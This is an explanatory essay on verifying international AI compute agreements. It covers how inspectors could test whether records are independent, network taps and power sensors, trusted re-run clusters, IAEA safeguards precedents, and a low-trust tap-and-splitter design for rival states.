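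A better test would change one source and see whether the others change too. With the laboratory's agreement, the scheduler's operator could record a test job that used 800 chip-hours as 700. A provider that measures usage separately would still bill for 800. If it billed for 700, that would show that its invoice depends on the scheduler accounts. Inspectors looking for copying would otherwise have to wait for a mistake to appear in both records, whereas this test introduces one deliberately. The inspectors should tell as few people as possible which entry is false, so that nobody can correct the invoice by hand, and should fix the entry afterwards.

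Inspectors could also test an administrator's power directly. In the five-record example, they could ask one of group G's administrators to try to change the test job in the billing system. If the administrator succeeds, the inspectors have found common control. If the attempt fails, the administrator may lack the necessary rights or may not have made a real effort.

Someone who controls every source can pass any of these tests by recording the test job honestly, then falsify the records of a different job the next day. Making the test look like ordinary work does not help, because the forger does not need to recognise it. They only need to know which jobs are forbidden and falsify only those records. A test can show that the provider's meter works independently on an ordinary night, but not that nobody can overwrite its readings later.

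Disguising the inspectors' job would matter more if the laboratory had to behave differently during tests. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. Similarly, a provider that normally copied the scheduler's figures could turn on a separate meter for the inspectors' job. Running the job at random times from ordinary-looking accounts would make this harder.

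### How far a search can lower c

The effect of each search depends on which kinds of common control it can detect. If c is 5%, the ceiling on the likelihood ratio is 20. A fingerprint search that finds nothing lowers c to about 2.7% at Fides's rate for active issuers, which raises the ceiling to about 36. At the 32% rate for all issuers, c would be about 3.5% and the ceiling about 29. If a laboratory disguised its systems, the ceiling would fall back towards 20.

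Copying detection and disturbance tests can be very good at detecting common origin. In the example of the two job logs, 1,000 copied jobs would contain about 20 shared mistakes, compared with almost none if the logs were independent. An inspector who could recognise even a few of them would be very likely to notice the copying. But these methods do little to detect an administrator who can alter two separately measured records. If common origin accounts for two of the five percentage points in c and inspectors rule it out completely, the other three points remain, so c is still about 3.1% and the ceiling is about 33. Using both methods would therefore add less than using one of them together with a search for shared administrators.

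Several searches help most if they miss different cases. Suppose inspectors carry out three searches, each of which detects half of all hidden control and never gives a false match. If the searches fail independently, only one case in eight escapes all three, so a clean result lowers c to about 0.65% and raises the ceiling to 153. But if all three detect the same careless controllers and miss the same careful ones, the second and third searches add nothing, and the ceiling is only 39.

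Even combined, these methods cannot prove that sources are independent. They detect signs that sources share systems, copy data or have taken part in a forgery, but one party can control several sources without leaving any such sign. WoSign completed its purchase of StartCom on 1 November 2015, but StartCom's certificates did not change until 18 December. For those 47 days, a comparison of their certificates would have shown two separate authorities, although WoSign already owned StartCom and could have given it orders. The share registers would have revealed the purchase during that time, but they would not reveal a contractor with administrator rights at two unrelated companies.

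The gap is widest for the arms-control sceptic. If the host state has never ordered the cloud provider or the electricity company to alter anything, their records will differ in format and in the mistakes they contain, and every test job will appear by the proper route. The state can still give the order on the day it needs a false record, so the sceptic would leave c close to 80%.

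## Whether inspectors' own instruments supply an independent source

A host state can wait until it needs false records before ordering its cloud companies and utilities to alter theirs, so an earlier search for common control would not find the order. Inspectors could respond by adding a source that the host never holds. They might attach recording devices to the laboratory's network cables, put power sensors on its racks and cameras in its machine rooms, and receive hashes of the data as the devices produce them.

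An instrument owned by the inspectors could help as much as an accurate foreign record, which raised the likelihood ratio in the sceptic's example from at most 1.25 to about 12.5. But this assumes that the host cannot interfere with the instrument, which sits in the host's building, runs on the host's electricity and contains chips that the inspectors did not make.

### Six layers of verification

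Baker and colleagues worked out what such instruments would have to do to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They call a set of methods a layer if it could in principle check compliance on its own. A layer would have to establish that the laboratory did the computing it declared, that this work followed the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that there were no undeclared data centres. Three of their six layers are technical, and the other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

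- Security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot, for example, allows a chip to run only approved system software, which could sign a certificate for every job.
- Network taps, which copy data passing between servers or chips.
- Analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power draw and temperature.

Cameras are only a supplement in this scheme. They could show that somebody had moved chips or opened a sensor's housing, but not what the chips were computing.

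### Comparing the instruments with declared work

Power sensors would extend the chip-hour accounting that inspectors could do with a utility meter. In the earlier example of a laboratory with 1,000 chips, the sensors would show the power used during the 50,000 chip-hours that the laboratory had deleted from its accounts.

The method has a margin of error because power draw varies by chip and by job. If the margin is 5% of the month's 720,000 chip-hours, or 36,000, inspectors will detect the missing 50,000 but not an experiment that keeps eight chips busy all month, which uses only 5,760. Baker and colleagues accept this limit and recommend external devices mainly for agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share. A ban on research may not be able to tolerate one, because some important experiments need fewer than eight chips.

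A laboratory could also hide work by claiming that its permitted jobs used more computing time than they did. To catch this, inspectors would re-run randomly chosen parts of the declared work on a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that they supply and operate. The laboratory would control what information leaves the cluster. If a job that supposedly took 1,000 chip-hours should have needed only 900, the other 100 may have gone to something else. Re-running the work also tests whether it produces the declared results. A dishonest laboratory might still construct data that pass this test without doing the declared work, and nobody yet knows which extra checks would prevent that.

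Network taps could reveal more about what the chips were doing by recording a random sample of the traffic, including the kernels, the small programs that the chips execute. The trusted cluster would re-run some kernels to check that they do what the laboratory says, then compare the sample with the declared code. This might expose a forbidden experiment relabelled as permitted work, which a power meter cannot detect. But Baker and colleagues say that showing a cluster ran only the declared code is an unsolved problem.

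The taps could also keep only a sample of the traffic, because a connection between servers can carry 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Connections between individual chips carry even more, and manufacturers would have to redesign them to make room for a tap. Taps placed further out are easier to install but miss more of the traffic. Baker and colleagues concede that these taps might be more a supplement to re-running the work than an independent guarantee.

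### Which parts exist

Many of the components are already on sale. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses 60 network devices to copy and timestamp its traffic. Data centres have cameras and power meters. Some AI chips offer Confidential Computing, which keeps a program and its data hidden even from the machine's owner and confirms which program ran. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

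Inspecting a suspect is much harder than running a safety test between willing partners. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that using these chip features to verify AI work still requires research and development. Nvidia's version for the H100 suits limited tasks on a single chip better than whole training runs. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions, and engineers often cannot repair a flaw in a chip after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

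Taps and sensors avoid that expense because inspectors can add them to existing machines. The missing parts are devices that both rival states would accept, tamper-proof housings, the trusted clusters and much of the analysis software.

### What the six layers have in common

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", meaning that each could provide its own evidence of compliance. One party might still be able to defeat several layers together, and a dependency graph can help to show whether it could. The table's middle column summarises Baker and colleagues' assessment of each layer. The last column is an inference from how the layers would work.

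| Layer | Readiness | Who might interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | On sale, but probably not secure enough | The chip's maker, or a government with power over it |
| Network taps | Need suitable devices and analysis methods | Technicians on site, or whoever can corrupt the trusted cluster |
| Analog sensors | Need suitable devices and analysis methods | Technicians on site, or whoever can corrupt the trusted cluster |
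| Whistleblower programmes | Could start soon | The host state, by threatening staff |
| Interviews | Could start soon | The host state, by threatening staff |
| National intelligence | In use in other fields | The government that runs the agency |

The taps and sensors measure different things, but both need the trusted cluster to make sense of the measurements. Suppose each misses a tenth of violations, and the host controls the ordinary records 80% of the time. If the two instruments fail independently, a violator's evidence is all clean with a probability of about

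0.80 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008,

so the likelihood ratio is 125. Now suppose that the host can corrupt the trusted cluster in 5% of cases and make it approve both sets of data. The probability becomes

0.80 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.048,

and the ratio falls to 21. Two instruments would then be worth less than twice as much as a single one that the host could not touch.

The trusted cluster may also share a supplier with the laboratory. Inspectors may want the same model of chip so that they can reproduce the laboratory's jobs closely, but a hidden flaw in that chip could then affect both the laboratory's machines and the computers meant to check them. To address this, Baker and colleagues suggest that the laboratory could convert its code to run on the inspectors' own hardware, and that inspectors could compare the results with a model of how the chip should perform. Without these measures, if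 the chips come from Nvidia and the laboratory uses Slurm, the scheduler accounts, chip telemetry, signed certificates and trusted cluster would all depend on Nvidia technology.

People are another shared weakness. The technicians who repair the taps, the guards at the door and the employees whom inspectors interview would mostly live in the host state, and a government that can threaten them might weaken five of the six layers at once. However, anyone who tampers with an instrument needs help from people who might talk, so the layers that rely on staff can also protect the technical ones. This is a good reason to combine the layers even though they are not independent.

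Intelligence work is the most separate layer, since it needs neither the host's permission nor equipment at the site. But other countries may be unable to check a spy agency's claims, and the agency may belong to a rival with reasons to lie. The six layers look more like four: the chips' own features, the instruments that use the trusted cluster, the people in the host state, and foreign intelligence. If the trusted cluster uses the same model of chip as the laboratory, the first two partly overlap.

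### How nuclear inspectors check what states tell them

The International Atomic Energy Agency has faced similar problems for decades. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the three streams of information the agency uses. The first is what a state reports about itself, the second is what the agency collects through inspections and other fieldwork, and the third is everything else, including news, scientific papers, the agency's databases and what states report about one another. Analysts compare the three and evaluate each state's nuclear programme roughly once a year.

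A nuclear plant submits an itemised list of its material, and inspectors compare the list with their own measurements. Krawec suggests a similar inventory of the chips, servers and network equipment in a data centre, but rates it as hard to achieve at present because no international body has the power to demand one.

The three streams are not necessarily independent sources, because the open-source stream includes government publications and company announcements, which may repeat what the state has already reported. The agency's database labels each item with its country and its publisher or author, if known. An AI inspectorate could also label where each claim originated, so that its analysts would not count one ministry's statement three times.

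The agency's standard agreement with countries that have no nuclear weapons, published in 1972, requires it to verify the findings of the national accounting system. This verification must include the agency's own measurements and observations.

That duty becomes complicated where two inspectorates visit the same plant. Euratom inspects nuclear sites in the European Union, and a joint body called ABACC inspects those in Brazil and Argentina. These regional bodies share some equipment with the international agency to save money and spare plant operators a second set of instruments. The international agency still has to reach its own conclusions, so it needs to authenticate the data by confirming that they came from the right instrument and that nobody has changed them.

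Inspectors put a camera in a housing that shows whether anyone has tampered with it, and they examine the seals when they visit. The camera signs each picture cryptographically, so a later change will invalidate the signature. Inspectors can also test a radiation detector with a source of known strength. These checks let two bodies share an instrument without either having to trust the other's copy of the data, but an error in the instrument will affect both.

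Inspectors can lose access to instruments they own. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the agency the recordings from some of its cameras, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. The agency knew at once that it had lost coverage, as the test-ban organisation did when the Russian stations stopped sending data, but it could not reconstruct what had happened while coverage was missing.

### Splitting a signal at the sensor

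Sometimes the best instrument for inspectors to use belongs to the plant they are inspecting. A nuclear fuel plant, for example, already weighs its containers, and a second scale for inspectors would cost money and slow production. The weight normally goes to the operator's computer, where somebody could change it before the inspectors saw it.

To prevent this, inspectors can place a small sealed box on the cable close to the scale. The box lets the signal continue to the operator's computer, but also makes a copy, adds a timestamp and a cryptographic signature, and sends it to storage that only the inspectors can open. If a container weighs 49.2 kilograms and the operator reports 50, the inspectors will still have the 49.2 reading. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and the European Commission have developed a device of this kind, the Enhanced Data Authentication System.

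The position of the box matters because the operator could still interfere with anything between the box and the scale. The operator could also put a false weight on the scale, which would make both copies wrong in the same way. Both copies come from the same reading, so their agreement shows that nobody altered the figure after the split, but it does not provide a second measurement. Inspectors have to test the scale with weights they bring themselves.

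At an AI data centre, inspectors could split the signal from the operator's power meter in the same way, or they could clamp their own current sensor around the supply cable. The clamp would give a second measurement, which would also expose a faulty or rigged meter. Splitting is more useful for network traffic, because the laboratory's real data exist only on its own cables.

### A design for states that trust no common chip

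A trusted cluster is a natural target because so much depends on it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way for rival states to check each other without relying on the same chip. It assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies work together to cheat.

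The design separates collecting evidence from evaluating it.

1. Taps on the cables between a group of AI servers and the outside world calculate hashes of all the traffic. They use fixed circuits without software, which leaves very little for a hacker to attack.
2. The hashes leave by optical fibre. A splitter sends the same light to the laboratory and the inspectors, so the laboratory can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. The laboratory keeps the traffic itself, or a means of reproducing it.
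3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The laboratory must bring the matching data into a sealed-off computer room in its own building, with no ordinary network connection.
4. At least three sets of computers there re-run the work. The laboratory's side trusts one, the inspectors another and a third party the last. A result leaves the room only if they agree.

A laboratory that can't produce matching data fails the check outright. If the computers can't reproduce the original output, the laboratory may have lied or something may have broken, so the inspectors investigate. They also investigate if the computers' results differ from one another.

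A tap on the cable improves on nightly deposits by record keepers, which give a forger until the evening to prepare a false file. The tap hashes the traffic as it passes, so a forger would have to send false data down the cable at the time and make sure it still matched the declared work when the computers re-ran it. Inspectors can also return to old hashes with better software, so a forger has to anticipate the methods of later years.

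The splitter is one of the few parts that both sides must trust, and it has no electronics. The simplest kind is two strands of glass fused so that some of the light enters each, and either side can examine the joint under a microscope. The laboratory may still worry that the inspectors' tap is hiding messages in the timing or brightness of its pulses. The laboratory's own equipment therefore receives the hashes, converts them from light to electricity and back, and sends them on in batches or at random times. A second splitter returns a copy to the inspectors' tap, which checks that the laboratory has not changed the hashes.

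These precautions seem justified because, as Cankaya points out, nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two hostile states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One of their systems, CIVET, analyses radiation measurements from a warhead and shows the inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

Repeating the work on different computers makes the trusted cluster a less attractive target. To pass off a forgery, the host would have to corrupt both the inspectors' computers and the third party's to give the same false answer. If it could corrupt each 5% of the time, and the two attempts were independent, it would succeed against both 0.25% of the time. In the earlier example, this would raise the likelihood ratio from 21 to about 100. If one flaw let the host corrupt both sets of computers, the ratio would return to 21. Cankaya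 therefore wants the two sets to have separate suppliers and little code in common. Complete separation will be hard to arrange because a few factories make most of the world's advanced chips.

### What random checks could find

Inspectors would re-run only a small random sample of the work. If a share p of the work is forbidden, the chance that n checks include some of it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for accomplices.

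The experiment on eight of 1,000 chips, which was too small for the power sensors to detect, accounts for 0.8% of the computing. If the inspectors sample in proportion to chip-hours, 300 checks have a 91% chance of including part of it. Random checks could therefore find small experiments that power readings would miss.

But the inspectors also have to recognise forbidden research. Cankaya distinguishes confirming that a computation happened as declared, which a re-run can do, from deciding whether it broke the rules, which may need judgement. If the checking software recognised only one forbidden piece in ten, the chance of detection would fall from 91% to 21%. Negotiators have not settled what counts as restricted research, so recognising it may be a bigger obstacle than the taps.

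The calculation also depends on the experiment leaving evidence at a tap. Most training traffic moves between chips inside the cluster, so the tapped perimeter may have to surround the whole cluster, or the taps may have to handle the much faster internal connections. A laboratory might also smuggle results out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya proposes filters, shielding and jamming to keep these routes very slow, since closing them completely would be much harder.

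Engineers still have to build most of this system and test it against attacks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the tap in more detail and estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has studied which network taps might be suitable and run early tests of a related method, which fills a computer's memory with random data to show that nothing else is stored there. The working draft leaves some questions open, including how to install the equipment securely.

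### Cost and confidentiality

Laboratories might object to the cost of putting a device on every cable. Cankaya expects that the equipment would have to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1%, to be politically acceptable. For 200,000 chips at $30,000 each, 1% is $60 million. A company that has spent $6 billion on chips could afford that, but the figure is a target, not an estimate from a working system. Inspectors could reduce the cost by putting one sensor on each rack instead of each chip and accepting larger errors.

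Confidentiality is a harder problem. A tap on a laboratory's cables would be well suited to spying, and the inspectors' computers would process the laboratory's models and its customers' data. The low-trust design therefore keeps the data in the building and lets out only hashes and short, agreed results. Some leaks would still be possible. For example, a malicious device could deliberately cause a fault and use the presence or absence of a result to send one bit of information. The two sides would need to agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

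### The inspectors' suppliers and governments

The host may have good reason to distrust the inspectors. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the equipment of United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, whatever the inspectors themselves had intended. If American companies supplied all the instruments for an AI treaty, China could suspect that the instruments were being used to spy or to produce false evidence.

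The splitters offer some protection against false accusations, because the laboratory has its own copy of everything the tap sends. If the inspectors claimed to have received a different hash, the laboratory could dispute it. The third party's computers offer the same kind of protection for the results, but a third party that depends on one of the rivals for its chips or its defence may not be impartial. The search for hidden common control should therefore include the inspectors' suppliers, maintenance contractors and funders, and the host should be able to take part in it.

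### Data centres that nobody declared

Instruments collect evidence only where somebody has installed them. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited declared nuclear facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, but accurate readings from those facilities did not reveal the secret weapons programme that Iraq was pursuing partly in other buildings at the same complex.

The same limit applies to taps and sensors. Suppose 30% of violators would use an undeclared data centre. All of them would have clean readings at their declared sites, so the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1/0.30, or about 3.3, even if every instrument were perfect and tamper-proof. The low-trust design is not meant to find such sites, and solving that problem may depend more on politics than on engineering.

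Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, so that large numbers could not be moved to a secret site unnoticed. Chips sold before the treaty would be difficult to trace. Satellite images, construction records and informants could also help, although a state might hide its computers underground or inside another kind of building. Baker and colleagues note that national intelligence services have often learned of nuclear violations before the International Atomic Energy Agency did.

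None of this would reliably reveal eight H100s, which fit in a single server that a laboratory could keep in an ordinary office.
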